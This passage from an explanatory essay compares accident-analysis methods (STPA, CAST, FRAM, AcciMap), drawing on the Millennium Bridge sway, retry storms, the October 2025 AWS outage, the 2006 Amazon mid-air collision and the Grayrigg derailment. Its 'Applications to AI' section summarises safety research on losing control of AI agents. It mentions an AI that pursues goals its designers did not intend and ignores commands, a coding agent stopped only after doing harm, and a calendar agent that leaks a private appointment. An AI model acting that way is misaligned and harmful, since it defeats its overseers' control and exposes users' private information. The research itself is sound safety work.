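The balance explanation also has a weakness, because it depends on how people decide where to put their feet. In one version of Model 1, walkers respond to their speed relative to the moving deck, and in another to their speed relative to the ground. In Belykh and colleagues' worked example, the first group takes energy out of the bridge and the second adds energy to it. Treadmill experiments with virtual reality provide limited evidence for the second rule, but a real crowd may contain both kinds of walker.

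### Whether the dampers settle the question

Both explanations predict that dampers will work, so the dampers' success is not evidence for one over the other. Arup raised c₀ and the sway stopped, as the balance explanation predicts. But the damping rate, ε, is in the numerator of Abdulrehem and Ott's formula, so doubling the damping also doubles the number of people needed for synchronised swaying.

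The critical number does not settle the question either. Abdulrehem and Ott's figure of 73, compared with 165, assumes much lighter damping than Belykh and colleagues used. With the heavier damping, their formula gives about 190. Arup's finding that each additional pedestrian contributed negative damping on average is also compatible with both explanations, because people who walk in step with a bridge can add energy to it too.

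The explanations differ about frequency. In Abdulrehem and Ott's model, a bridge is most vulnerable when its frequency matches the average stride frequency, and the critical number rises with the square of the mismatch. With their values, a 10% mismatch multiplies the critical number by about 2.6. In Models 1 and 2 of Belykh and colleagues, the critical number is lowest when the bridge's frequency is about 1.3 times that of the walkers, and in Model 3 about 1.1 times. Negative damping also occurs over a much wider range of frequencies than synchronisation allows. The Clifton measurements fit this better. Together with the order of events in the simulations, they make the balance explanation the more likely one.

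The older explanation, that synchronised walkers made the Millennium Bridge sway, still appears in *A Review on Comfort of Pedestrian Bridges Under Human-Induced Vibrations* and *Experimental Evaluation of Pedestrian-Induced Multiaxial Gait Loads on Footbridges*. Engineers who believe this and fit dampers will get a stable bridge, so their success gives them no reason to doubt the explanation.

### Metastable failures

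In the drone and bridge examples, the threshold is a value of some property of the system, and almost any disturbance will grow once the system crosses it. A metastable failure also depends on the size of the disturbance. An example is the retry storm, in which repeated requests keep a server overloaded after a surge has passed.

*Modeling Metastability* (Farahbakhsh, Haeberlen and colleagues, 2025) reduces the retry storm to a few equations. In its example, a server handles three requests per round and has room for ten in its queue. When more than four are waiting, clients start to send repeats, up to three per round. A burst of nine requests clears within six rounds. After a burst of ten, the queue settles at seven and stays there even if clients send nothing new, because three repeats arrive each round to replace the three requests the server handles.

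They prove that such a failure requires a loop. Without a loop, the output depends only on what arrived during some fixed number of recent rounds. If one copy of such a system received a burst and another did not, both must behave identically once the burst is older than that number of rounds, so the burst cannot have a lasting effect. But a loop is not enough by itself. An ordinary queue has a loop, because its length depends on its own earlier length, yet without the repeats this server always recovers.

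Huang and colleagues work out how lightly an operator must load a system to be sure that it will recover. If an overload can multiply the load by at most w and divide the capacity by at most v, the system always recovers when

normal load < normal capacity / (w × v)

Clients that retry at most twice can triple the load, so the safe load is a third of capacity if capacity does not fall. If they retry without limit, no load is safe. Operators knowingly run above the safe load because it is much cheaper. For example, a system whose database can answer 300 requests per second can serve 3,000 if a cache, a fast store of recent answers, handles 90% of them. When the cache fails, the database receives ten times the load it can handle.

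Simulation can locate such thresholds before a system fails. Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Metastable Failures*, simulated a server that handles 10 requests per second and normally receives 5. Clients give up after five seconds and retry up to five times. They raised the load to 15 requests per second for ten minutes and then returned it to 5. The server recovered when its queue had room for 35 requests, but with room for 150 it had still not recovered half an hour later. A full queue of 150 takes about 15 seconds to clear, so clients have given up before the server reaches their requests, while a queue of 35 takes 3.5 seconds. An engineer might well have chosen the longer queue as a precaution, because it turns fewer requests away.

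Isaacs and colleagues then reproduced the failure with a test service on Amazon's real communications software. The results broadly matched the simulation, but the share of retries after the surge was 20% higher, and the team had not yet found out why. They say the modelling has little practical value to the people who run a service until a test on the actual system confirms it.

### The Amazon outage of October 2025

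AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes how DynamoDB, a database on which many other Amazon services depend, became unreachable in the company's northern Virginia cloud region at 11:48 pm Pacific time on 19 October 2025. Amazon runs several copies of the program that updates the database's internet address records. After an unusual delay, one copy overwrote a new set of records with an old one. Another copy then deleted the old set as out of date, which left the address blank. Engineers had restored the records by 2:25 am.

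The trigger was gone, but customers still could not start new virtual servers. A management program keeps a lease on each of the physical machines that host these servers, and it needs the database to renew the leases. Many leases had expired during the outage. When the database came back, the program tried to renew them all, but there were so many that attempts timed out before finishing. Each failed attempt went back into the queue and added to the work. AWS calls this "congestive collapse". Its engineers had no established procedure for it, and they made progress only after 4:14 am, when they limited incoming work and restarted some of the machines running the program. By 5:28 am, about three hours after the original fault ended, every lease was restored.

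A second loop formed later that morning. New servers came into service before their network connections were ready, so health checks on working equipment alternated between failing and passing. These changing results overloaded the health-check system, which slowed down and triggered automatic switching that took working capacity out of service. Engineers ended the loop at 9:36 am by turning off the automatic switching.

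AWS identifies the clash between the two updating programs, an ordinary bug, as the root cause of the database failure. It reports no comparable bug in the lease manager. By the counterfactual test, the clash caused everything that followed, but it does not explain why the trouble continued after 2:25 am. AWS plans to address both problems by fixing the clash, testing the lease manager's recovery at scale, and limiting incoming work in its network system according to queue length.

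Huang and colleagues attribute at least 4 of 15 major AWS outages in the decade before their study to metastable failures. Facebook's *Solving the mystery of link imbalance* describes one such failure that the company could not explain for more than two years. Brooker thinks *Metastable failures in distributed systems*, the 2021 paper that introduced the framework, overstates how new the problem is, because such issues are well known in control engineering, health care and operations research.

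### Causes in the parts and in the whole

In each case, an investigator could look for the cause at either of two levels. The micro-level causes are the rules the parts follow, such as the drones' 0.3, the walkers' foot placement and the clients' five-second limit. The system-level causes are quantities such as loop gain, total damping and the ratio of load to capacity.

There is a good case for describing the cause at the system level. The drones' deviations grow at a gain of 1.2, whether that comes from four neighbours with a response of 0.3 or three with a response of 0.4. Naming the 0.3 response alone as the cause would be misleading, because it is harmless with three neighbours. The but-for test also gives strange results for individual parts. If 200 similar people walk on a bridge that becomes unstable at 165, removing any one of them leaves it unstable. On Chockler and Halpern's scale,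 each walker's responsibility is 1/36, because 35 others would have to leave before removing that walker made the bridge stable. Saying that the crowd was above the critical number is more informative.

Nobody can change the gain without changing the parts or their arrangement. The analyst calculates it from the drones' response and the number of neighbours, so it is not a separate cause. Listing the parts, their arrangement and the gain as three contributing factors would count the same thing twice.

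The analyst also has to choose the right system-level quantity. Farahbakhsh and colleagues criticize earlier work for equating metastable failure with overload, which they regard as a symptom. They describe an incident on a large gaming platform in which the number of active servers kept rising and falling. Engineers who watched only for high latency and low output could miss such a failure.

The level of analysis an investigator needs depends on their purpose. A system-level measurement may be enough to repair a particular system. Arup could measure how much damping each pedestrian removed and add more damping without knowing why people place their feet as they do. Predicting how a different system will behave usually requires the right micro-level rules. Suppose a new footbridge sways naturally at 0.4 cycles per second, while people's strides push it from side to side about once per second.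 If synchrony is the cause, the designer can reasonably leave out the expensive dampers, because nobody is likely to slow down by a factor of 2.5 to match the bridge. If balance is the cause, a large enough crowd could still make the bridge sway.

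## Tracing causes through control loops with STPA and CAST

Feedback loops can also keep a system safe. A thermostat, for example, keeps a room near a chosen temperature by measuring the temperature and turning the heating on or off. Nancy Leveson, the critic of fault trees, treats safety as something many such loops maintain together, with software, crews, managers and regulators as the controllers. She calls her model of accidents STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). Analysts use two methods based on it, STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) to look for possible accidents in advance and CAST (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory) to explain past ones.

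### Safety as a control problem

In STAMP, safety is an emergent property because it depends on how the parts of a system interact. Whether an aircraft is at a safe distance, for instance, depends on the position of other objects. Safety therefore requires constraints, such as a minimum distance between aircraft, and controllers to enforce them. A loss results from inadequate control, which means that the controllers did not prevent the system from breaking a constraint. This can happen when a component fails, but also when every controller follows its rules and the rules are wrong or incomplete.

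Leveson and Thomas (2018) describe the basic control loop in the *STPA Handbook*. A controller sends commands, or control actions, to a controlled process and receives feedback about the results. It chooses its commands using decision rules and a process model, which is what the controller believes about the current state of the process. Many accidents happen because the process model is wrong.

Thomas (2024) gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander, which had sensors on its legs to detect the landing so that the software could shut down the engines. The legs vibrated as they unfolded, the sensors registered a landing, and the software shut down the engines about 40 metres above the surface. According to Leveson and Thomas, these false signals were normal behaviour for the legs, but the software's requirements did not mention them.

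Missing feedback can also cause trouble. Pilots at the University of Graz kept breaking the pedals of a flight simulator, although the pedals did not break in the real aircraft. When a real aircraft comes to a stop, its nose dips slightly. The simulator did not reproduce this movement, so the pilots braked longer and harder than they needed to. Leveson and Thomas think the best solution is to add the missing movement to the software, rather than buy stronger pedals or retrain the pilots.

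### The four steps of STPA

Analysts begin by deciding which losses they want to prevent and which hazards could lead to them. A hazard is a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss under the worst conditions in its surroundings. Leveson and Thomas advise against naming components or causes at this stage, because analysts may overlook less obvious causes later. For the drone swarm, "two drones are less than 2 m apart" is a hazard (the distance is illustrative), but "a receiver breaks" is not, because it names a component. Reversing the hazard gives the constraint that drones must stay at least 2 m apart.

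The second step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what. Controllers with more authority go higher, command arrows point down and feedback arrows point up. In the swarm, the operator is at the top and can order the drones to spread out or land. Below the operator, each drone has a controller that commands the motors, receives the drone's position through the filter and reports any faults to the operator. The drones have no authority over one another, so their position broadcasts appear as sideways arrows.

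These sideways arrows complete the loop of mutual correction, which a fault tree or an ordinary Bayesian network could not include.

In the third step, analysts work through the commands and look for ways in which each could lead to a hazard. STPA distinguishes four types of unsafe control action:

| Type | Example from the swarm |
|---|---|
| Not provided | The operator does not order the drones to spread out when they have bunched |
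| Provided when harmful | A controller moves its drone by 0.3 of each neighbour's deviation when it has four neighbours |
| Wrong time or order | A controller corrects for a neighbour's deviation after the neighbour has returned to its place |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | A controller keeps pushing its drone sideways after the drone has reached its new position |

Each entry includes a context, because engineers would not build in a command that was always unsafe. The context has to describe the actual state of the system, not what the controller believes about it. Leveson and Thomas say the four types are provably complete. Analysts may still miss unsafe actions, because they have to think of the contexts themselves, and nothing in the list of types would prompt them to consider a drone with four neighbours.

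The fourth step is to write loss scenarios, which explain why a controller might take an unsafe action, or why a safe command might have no effect. In this scenario, every controller in the swarm meets its specification:

1. A drone receives a false position that lies within the permitted range, so its filter accepts it.
2. The drone's controller now has a wrong process model. It believes that the drone is 1 m out of place and moves it by 1 m.
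3. The next reading is correct, but the neighbours have already received the drone's new position. Each of them moves by 0.3 m in response.
4. The drones have bunched and each has four neighbours, so the corrections grow.
5. The operator has instructions to spread the drones out if any of them reports a fault. None of them has a fault to report, so the operator does nothing and the drones collide.

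The scenario shows that a requirement is missing, because no controller is responsible for limiting the drones' combined response when they bunch together. One remedy, which the fault tree did not suggest, would be for each drone to respond less to each neighbour when it has more of them.

However, STPA does not show that four neighbours are too many. Leveson and Thomas explain that a control structure is not a simulation and does not usually represent physical proximity, so a bunched swarm and a well-spaced one may have the same diagram. The analyst would have to calculate the loop gain or run a simulation to confirm that the corrections grow.

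### CAST after an accident

In CAST, investigators use the same kind of diagram to work out why the controls did not prevent an accident. For each controller, they try to establish its responsibilities, its model of the system it controlled, and why its actions made sense at the time.

Leveson applies this approach to the explosion during the restart at Shell's Moerdijk plant. The operators increased the heat when it was already too high and did not use the manual trip switches. They had no training in starting up the plant, and they thought that alarms and pressure swings were normal during a start-up. They also believed that the reactor was starting too slowly, since their displays did not show how fast the temperature was rising. Many investigators would call the operators' actions human error and stop before finding these reasons.

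Leveson then examines the higher levels of the control structure. Engineers had set up the automatic control system for normal running, so it gave the operators little help. Managers had let operators who lacked the necessary experience write the start-up instructions, and no safety expert had reviewed them. Changes in the catalyst had already led to similar incidents at other Shell plants. Government inspectors mostly checked that the company had the right procedures on paper. Some of the explanation remains guesswork, because the official report does not say why the designers left out an emergency stop.

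Leveson (2020) writes in *Safety III* that there is "no such thing as a root cause". Investigators who use CAST still have to stop tracing causes somewhere, and in practice they stop at the edge of the control structure diagram, so if they leave out the regulator, for example, they will not find any causes at the regulator.

Organisational causes can also form loops. In Leveson's account of the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, pressure to launch led to more launches, their success raised expectations, and higher expectations increased the pressure. Meanwhile, budget cuts and growing confidence weakened the safety programme, and these changes seemed harmless because no accident followed immediately. An explanation that started with the foam that hit the shuttle would leave out these causes. But it is much harder to test whether budget cuts caused the accident than whether the foam did,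 because nobody knows what NASA would have done with more money.

### Adding security

A controller with a false process model is dangerous whether the error is accidental or deliberate, so Leveson thinks analysts can handle security the same way as safety. Her example is Stuxnet, malicious software that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme. On her account, it made the controller underestimate the centrifuges' speed, so the controller sped them up until they wore out.

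STPA-SafeSec extends STPA to deal with attacks more explicitly. Analysts write security constraints alongside the safety constraints, for example that drones must accept only genuine position signals. They also link the control structure to a diagram of the actual devices and network connections, and look for places where an attacker could forge, alter or block a message.

Basic STPA can already include both a broken receiver and a forged signal as causes of a false position. The second diagram helps analysts see where the forgery could enter and what might stop it. This is useful because a receiver may break at any time, whereas an attacker can wait until the drones have bunched.

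### Applications to AI

Researchers have recently applied STPA to AI systems, particularly language models that act as agents. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) modelled an AI company's internal use of such an agent and the people and software overseeing it, and identified causal factors such as late intervention and misleading feedback. Mylius concludes that STPA can find factors that unstructured methods "may" miss. This is a weaker claim than saying that another method missed them in a direct comparison.

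Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, took a more general approach. They modelled a single loop in which people control a system that contains an AI, and went through its components one at a time to see how the people could lose control. They considered only the period when the system is in operation. Their causal factors include:

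- **Human controllers.** They may be too slow, depend on the AI too much to shut it down, or relax their rules because nothing has gone wrong yet.
- **Process model.** The controllers may overestimate or underestimate the AI's abilities, or fail to notice that its surroundings have changed.
- **Controlled system.** The AI may pursue goals its designers did not intend and ignore commands that conflict with them.
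- **Commands and feedback.** Either may be late, missing or wrong.

Barrett and colleagues tried their list on an imaginary intelligence agency that uses AI to look for bomb threats in chat messages, and found the list straightforward to use. They did not compare it with a framework based on any other method. They also left out interactions between AI agents, a likely source of emergent misbehaviour.

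Several studies followed in 2026. One of them, *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026), models a typical AI company that uses a coding agent on its own software. Its control structure has three controllers: the safety team, the software engineers and the agent itself. In one scenario, the safety team orders a shutdown only after the agent has done harm. This can happen without any component failing, because the team may have recognised the danger in time but been delayed by internal procedures, or the warning may have reached it late.

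Carlucci and colleagues also used a related method, STECA, to look for gaps in AI companies' published safety policies. They found that the policies named a controller with authority to expand an AI system's deployment but none with authority to reduce it. They acknowledge that the companies may have one internally. They compared their results with what tests of the AI model alone could reveal, but they did not run a fault tree or an FMEA on the same system. They rejected those methods in advance, partly because they regard fault trees as limited to component failures, which is too narrow a view.

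*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) examines a simpler system, a calendar agent that can read events, change them and send emails. A user adds a private medical appointment that clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and reveals the appointment when it tells the user's colleagues why. There is no attacker, and reading the calendar and sending emails are each harmless alone.

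Doshi and colleagues adapted STPA to derive two rules for an agent: its emails must not contain information that must be kept private from the recipient, and it must notify everyone invited to an event when the event changes. They wrote the rules in a formal language and used a program to check every sequence of actions up to a fixed length. The program quickly found sequences that leaked private information when the rules were absent, but none when they were applied. The agent could still reschedule meetings under the rules.

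Others have adapted STPA to different parts of AI development. *RL-STPA* (2026) reinterprets STPA's steps for systems that learn their behaviour by trial and error rather than following decision rules that engineers write directly. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to software that uses a language model to help with STPA. One hazard it identifies is that a report goes out before anyone has resolved its errors.

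### A comparison at a fertiliser plant

STPA's supporters claim that it finds more causes than older methods. Leveson and Thomas wrote in 2018 that, in all the comparisons made so far, STPA had found every scenario the traditional methods found and many more. In 2026, Leveson wrote more cautiously that there had been very few scientific comparisons with HAZOP, the older method based on deviations, and that the published ones had methodological weaknesses.

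The comparison she considers best, published in 2022, involved a system that removes carbon dioxide at a fertiliser plant. Before the plant opened, an experienced team carried out a HAZOP and recommended 436 actions, but the plant later had a hydrogen fire. The HAZOP team had missed one contributing factor, which was that a gas valve needed to close when another part of the plant shut down. A second team, which did not know about the fire, then applied STPA using only information from before the plant opened. It identified the causes and recommended measures that would have prevented the fire, with less than half as many people as the HAZOP team and less than half the time.

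This is good evidence that STPA can find a real problem in advance, but the comparison favoured STPA. The researchers chose a plant where HAZOP had already missed something, so on that incident STPA could only do as well or better. A fair comparison would also include incidents that HAZOP had predicted. Leveson does not say how many recommendations the STPA team made, so it is unclear how easily the plant's managers could have picked out the important ones. John Thomas, who co-wrote the STPA handbook, also appears to be one of the study's authors.

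### Probabilities and priorities

STPA gives no probability for a loss scenario. Leveson and Thomas defend this by saying that STPA is a worst-case method, meant to identify behaviour that engineers should prevent however likely it is. They also argue that probabilities assume random failures, and that software and people don't fail randomly. In STAMP, risk depends on how well the controls can enforce the constraints.

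This is a reasonable response to unreliable numbers, such as the fault tree's estimate for the swarm, which was about fifteen times too low. But an operator still has to decide whether to fly and which problem to fix first. Leveson and Thomas suggest ranking the results by the losses they lead to. This ranking would separate fatal accidents from delays, but it would not help with the swarm, where every scenario ends in the same collision.

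VTT, a Finnish research centre, treats setting priorities as an extension to basic STPA. Carlucci and colleagues left their hazards unranked because public information about AI companies is too limited to support estimates of likelihood or severity. They think a company with access to its own incident records should do the ranking.

### Dependence on the diagram

The results also depend on who draws the control structure. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that other analysts would plausibly draw different diagrams and identify different hazards from the same sources. They argue that this is true of qualitative safety methods in general, and that STPA at least lets others inspect the analysts' judgements. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) offers a more formal way to write loss scenarios, partly so that reviewers can find gaps.

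Leveson and Thomas add that mistakes about who controls whom usually make little difference. If an analyst labels a command as feedback, for example, the danger of a late command will still turn up later as the danger of late feedback. But if the diagram has no arrow for the command at all, the danger won't turn up this way.

Leveson and Thomas give the example of a car rental company in Washington State that fitted its cars with an anti-theft device, which disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. When customers took the cars on ferries, the ferry's movement set off the devices, and the cars could not drive off, which brought the ferry system to a standstill. Leveson and Thomas rightly point out that no part of the cars had failed. But to find the problem with STPA, an analyst at the rental company would have had to think of ferries, and an analyst at the ferry company would have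 had to know about the device.

A diagram can also go out of date. In *Strengths and Limitations of Existing STAMP Tools*, Pettersson, Axelsson and colleagues tested five software tools on the management of a pandemic, which involves many independent organisations. All five supported the steps of STPA but scaled poorly to such a large system. An earlier study by the same group had found that a single control structure was not enough, because the relationships between the organisations change over time. The swarm has the same difficulty, since the sideways arrows change whenever drones move in or out of range.

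Drawing more diagrams takes time, and people disagree about how expensive STPA is. Leveson says that comparisons in other industries found it cheaper than standard methods, while *Who Analyses the Analyser?* identifies cost as the main obstacle to its wider use. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026), the full method was so complex that the researchers asked participants only to map the system, then used the maps in their own analysis.

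### Whether "inadequate control" explains too much

Leveson defines control so broadly that almost any accident can count as inadequate control. Besides commands, it includes design, maintenance, regulation, insurance, workplace culture and even self-interest. A safety constraint restates a hazard as something the system must prevent. If drones must stay at least 2 m apart, any collision between them breaks that constraint, so by definition the controls were inadequate, whatever caused the collision. Attributing the collision to inadequate control therefore explains no more than attributing it to "emergent behaviour".

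Leveson's writings suggest a reply. She describes STAMP as a general model of how accidents happen, which analysts need tools such as STPA and CAST to apply. She intends the model to be broad, covering all the causes in older models and more. On this view, investigators use "inadequate control" to decide where to look, and what they find there explains the accident. The safety researcher Erik Hollnagel has objected that STAMP is still linear, but Leveson correctly answers that it allows for causal loops and indirect influences.

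Her reply works for specific findings. For example, investigators can check whether the operators' displays showed how fast the temperature was rising, and the finding was that they did not. Whether this omission contributed to the Moerdijk explosion is a counterfactual question. The operators were heating the reactor because they thought it was starting too slowly, so they might have stopped if they had seen the rate. But they also thought the alarms were normal, so they might have ignored the display too. CAST does not settle this, although a simulator experiment with operators might.

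Naming a missing control after an accident is also too easy. A rule against flying drones in groups would have prevented the collision, but its absence explains little. A missing control is a useful explanation only if somebody could realistically have provided it and there is evidence that it would have worked. Doshi and colleagues have such evidence for the calendar agent, at least within their model, because they ran the same check with and without the missing rules.

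## Tracing causes through variability and organisational levels with FRAM and AcciMap

An analyst who looks for inadequate control concentrates on what went wrong. Erik Hollnagel, who objected that STAMP is still linear, thinks investigators should first find out how the same work normally goes well. In his view, people succeed and fail in much the same way. Instructions never cover every situation, so people adjust to the time, tools and information they have. These adjustments are approximate and usually good enough, but occasionally several combine badly.

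Hollnagel's method for studying such combinations is the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM). Patriarca (2020) dates its first description to 2004, when it was still called the Functional Resonance Accident Model.

### Functions and their six aspects

Hollnagel (2018), in *The Functional Resonance Analysis Method*, sets out four steps:

1. List the functions, which are the things that people, organisations or machines have to do, and describe each by six aspects.
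2. Describe how each function can vary, and how it did vary on a particular occasion.
3. Look for couplings through which these variations could combine.
4. Recommend ways to monitor the variations and to dampen or encourage them.

For the drone swarm, the list might include "to prepare the flight", which the operators do, and "to estimate position" and "to hold formation", which each drone does. The table describes "to hold formation", using the definitions in a presentation by Hollnagel (2017):

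| Aspect | Meaning | "To hold formation" |
|---|---|---|
| Input | What starts the function, or what it turns into the output | The drone's own position and its neighbours' broadcasts |
| Output | The result | The drone's new place in the swarm |
| Precondition | What must be true before the function can begin | The drone is in the air |
| Resource | What the function needs or uses up | Battery power |
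| Control | What supervises or regulates the function | The correction rule and the planned spacing |
| Time | Limits on when the function happens | It must finish before the next broadcast |

Two functions are coupled if the output of one supplies any aspect of the other except its output. When the operators prepare a flight, they choose the planned spacing, which controls "to hold formation", and the filter's permitted range, which controls "to estimate position". The function "to hold formation" takes the estimated position as an input. The drone's new position then affects its next estimate, which completes a loop.

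The analyst next asks how each function varies in everyday use. In built-up areas, the operators widen the filter's range and plan a closer formation, which gives each drone four neighbours instead of three. A reflected signal also sometimes throws a drone's estimate off by 1 m. When all three variations coincide, the error grows until drones collide. In the earlier illustrative figures, 94% of flights in built-up areas still end safely, so the operators have little reason to think their adjustments are dangerous.

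Hollnagel calls such a combination functional resonance, by analogy with the small, repeated pushes that can make a structure shake violently. FRAM has an advantage here over the fault tree and the Bayesian network, which did not prompt the analyst to consider where the flights took place. Anyone who asks the operators how they prepare a flight is likely to hear about the buildings. But like STPA's control structure, the FRAM diagram is the same whether there are three neighbours or four.

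### The collision over the Amazon

On 29 September 2006, a Boeing 737 flying south from Manaus collided with a Legacy business jet flying north to Manaus. The jet had taken off from São José dos Campos and passed over Brasília. Both aircraft were at 37,000 feet on the same airway, and their left wings struck each other. All 154 people on the Boeing died, while the seven on the Legacy survived an emergency landing. ICAO's *Synopsis* of the official report calls the accident probably one of the most complex that anyone has had to investigate.

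The researcher Paulo de Carvalho studied it with FRAM. An early version of the analysis, by Carvalho and Gomes (2008), in *Normal people in normal organizations*, covers planning, communication, radar monitoring and collision warning. The table combines their account with findings from the official Brazilian investigation, CENIPA's *Final Report* (2008):

| Function | How it varied | What followed |
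|---|---|---|
| To plan the flight | The jet's manufacturer prepared the plan, as was usual | The pilots did not know the planned altitudes well |
| To clear the flight | Controllers gave 37,000 feet without saying where it should end | The pilots stayed at 37,000 feet after Brasília, where the plan was to descend to 36,000 |
| To report altitude | The Legacy's transponder, which sends its altitude to radar, went into standby | Controllers lost the exact altitude, and neither crew received a collision warning |
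| To monitor the flight | Controllers treated the missing data as normal | They assumed that the Legacy had descended |
| To hand over a shift | The outgoing controller gave the altitude as 36,000 feet | His replacement did not question it |
| To keep radio contact | Nobody told the pilots to change frequency in time | At least 26 calls failed |

The variations combined because each removed a check that might have exposed another. A working transponder would have shown that the Legacy was still at 37,000 feet, and a controller in radio contact could have asked the crew for their altitude. Without the transponder, radar could only estimate altitude. It put the Legacy at 33,400 feet at one point and at 37,200 feet ten seconds later, so a controller had reason to disregard a reading that contradicted the plan.

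De Carvalho's (2011) full study, *The use of Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) in a mid-air collision*, traces the variability to limits on equipment, training, time and supervision. He concludes that pilots, controllers, supervisors and equipment together failed to close the control loops for monitoring the flight, even though conditions were normal and no catastrophic failure had occurred.

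### Whether anyone made an error

Kaloudi and Li use this accident as an example of harm from normal operations. They write that it happened "without any root cause of catastrophic equipment failures or human errors". The official investigation supports the claim about equipment failures but not the one about human errors.

Tests of the Legacy's transponder and collision warning system found no fault, and CENIPA concluded that material factors did not contribute. The contributing factors it lists include training, air traffic control, cockpit coordination, judgment, planning and oversight, and it defines judgment and planning as kinds of pilot error. According to CENIPA, the pilots accidentally put the transponder into standby and failed to notice for 54 minutes. Controllers did not correct the Legacy's altitude or follow the procedures for a lost transponder signal. Kaloudi and Li cite a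 2009 article, apparently AeroSafety World (2009), which reported that both pilots and controllers had lost awareness of the situation.

A weaker version of their statement, that no single error was enough, is defensible. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which took part in the investigation, supports this in its *U.S. Summary Comments on the Draft Final Report of the Aircraft Accident*. It attributes the loss of effective air traffic control to a combination of individual and institutional factors. It largely accepts CENIPA's facts but gives a different probable cause, that controllers had cleared both aircraft to fly in opposite directions at the same altitude. It also doubts that the pilots' planning contributed directly.

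The NTSB qualifies the finding about equipment too. When the Legacy passed Brasília, the controllers' display automatically replaced the altitude they had authorised with the one in the flight plan. The NTSB thinks this misled a controller into believing that someone had already told the pilots to descend. The display was working as designed, but the design may have contributed to the accident. According to AIN (2009), the international controllers' federation also emphasised design, saying that pilots and controllers had both fallen victim to "system traps".

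Whether an action counts as an error or as normal variation depends partly on the standard of comparison. CENIPA found that leaving out part of a clearance broke the rules but had become routine. A FRAM analyst would be right to call it normal, and an investigator comparing it with the rules would be right to call it an error. The transponder is a harder case for FRAM, because accidentally switching it off and not noticing for almost an hour does not sound like everyday work. If normal variation includes every departure that stops short of catastrophe, we learn little from finding that an accident arose from it. Records of how often crews made this mistake without harm would help settle whether it was normal. Evidence about the controllers' everyday work was also incomplete, because those involved at Brasília refused interviews, and CENIPA could only hypothesise about some of the reasons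 for their actions.

### AcciMap's organisational levels

FRAM does not arrange functions in levels. Jens Rasmussen, who described the stop-rule for tracing causes, took a different approach in 1997 with the AcciMap. He thought that the normal efforts of many people throughout an organisation could prepare an accident over a long time, and that an ordinary variation in one person's behaviour could then release it. Investigators therefore need to follow decisions from the top of society down to the equipment. The diagram usually has six levels:

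1. National government
2. Regulators and industry associations
3. Company management and local government
4. Technical and operational management
5. Physical processes and the actions of people on the spot
6. Equipment and surroundings

The analyst searches the evidence for decisions, actions, their consequences, and background conditions that need no further explanation, and puts each in a box at the level where it occurred. An arrow from one box to another means the first influenced the second. A budget decision at level 3 might lead to fewer staff at level 4, then to a hurried repair at level 5. Arrows can also join boxes at the same level, so the sequence of physical events runs across the lower part of the diagram.

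### Three analyses of the Grayrigg derailment

*Systems thinking, the Swiss Cheese Model and accident analysis* (Underwood and Waterson, 2013) compares AcciMap with STAMP and with a method based on the Swiss cheese model. In the psychologist James Reason's model, slices of cheese represent an organisation's defences, holes represent their weaknesses, and an accident happens when the holes line up. Critics say the model describes accidents as a simple sequence, but Reason and his co-authors reply that it describes an unlikely combination of factors from different levels of a system. Underwood and Waterson used a version from the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), which sorts factors into events, individual actions, local conditions, safeguards and organisational influences.

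They applied all three methods to a derailment near Grayrigg in north-west England. On 23 February 2007, an express train came off the track at a set of points, the movable rails that direct trains from one track to another. One passenger died and 30 people were seriously injured. The bars that held the movable rails in place had failed one after another. A joint on one bar had come apart, and the gap between the rails was too wide, so passing wheels struck one of the rails and damaged the other bars. A local manager was due to inspect the points on 18 February. He had combined two inspections because staff and time on the track were limited, and he forgot to inspect the points. Maintenance records wrongly showed that he had inspected them.

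The three methods arranged this material differently:

| Method | What it showed most clearly | What it left out or made harder to see |
|---|---|---|
| ATSB model | The local conditions and weak safeguards behind a few individual actions | The context of managers' decisions, and feedback that managers lacked |
| AcciMap | The context of managers' decisions and how their effects reached the track | The structure of responsibilities, and feedback that managers lacked |
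| STAMP | Who was responsible for each constraint, and what information they had | The whole accident in one picture |

The AcciMap links local policy on track access to the shorter time for inspections, and the missed inspection to the undetected damage. The ATSB chart shows that the infrastructure company's general approach to maintenance weakened many separate safeguards. The STAMP analysis separates the company responsible for the points from the one that maintained the train. It also raised the question of whether years of reorganisation had made the railway less safe, but Underwood and Waterson did not have enough information to answer it. STAMP took them about twice as long as either of the other methods.

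They concluded that all three methods can support a systemic analysis, and that the Swiss cheese model remains viable. All three analyses used the same official report, so the comparison is better evidence of how the methods organise facts than of how well they find them. The report had nothing about national government, so the top level of the AcciMap stayed empty. One researcher did the ATSB and STAMP analyses and the other did the AcciMap, so some of the differences may reflect the analysts rather than the methods. The two discussed their results until they agreed. They did not measure AcciMap's reliability, but rated it as low because the method comes with little guidance.

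### What resonance and arrows claim

By Hollnagel's own definition, each variation that contributes to functional resonance is a partial cause of the outcome. He defines a cause as something solely or partly responsible for an effect, and he says that variation in one function can affect and amplify variation in another. Taken literally, his description of the outcomes as "non-causal (emergent)" contradicts this and would mean that FRAM cannot trace causes at all. In the drone example, the close formation is also an INUS condition in Mackie's sense, and it passes the but-for test because the 1 m error would have died out without it. Hollnagel's argument is stronger against the assumption that a bad outcome must come from a malfunction or a mistake of similar size.

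FRAM's analogy with physical resonance is loose. An engineer who knows a structure's natural frequency, its damping and the force on it can calculate how far it will shake. FRAM has no equivalent quantities, so "resonance" means only that ordinary variations coincided and had an unexpectedly large effect. An investigator who attributes an accident to resonance still has to identify the couplings that produced that effect.

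An AcciMap arrow is a more definite causal claim, but "influenced" can mean several things. The wheels broke the remaining bars by striking the rail, and the bars would probably have held otherwise. The limited time on the track may only have made the manager more likely to forget, and he might have forgotten anyway. AcciMap uses the same kind of arrow for both links. The ATSB chart uses dashed lines for links that are possible but not probable, which shows the reader where the evidence is weak. Investigators could also test every arrow as in Why-Because Analysis, but many organisational factors would fail such a strict test.

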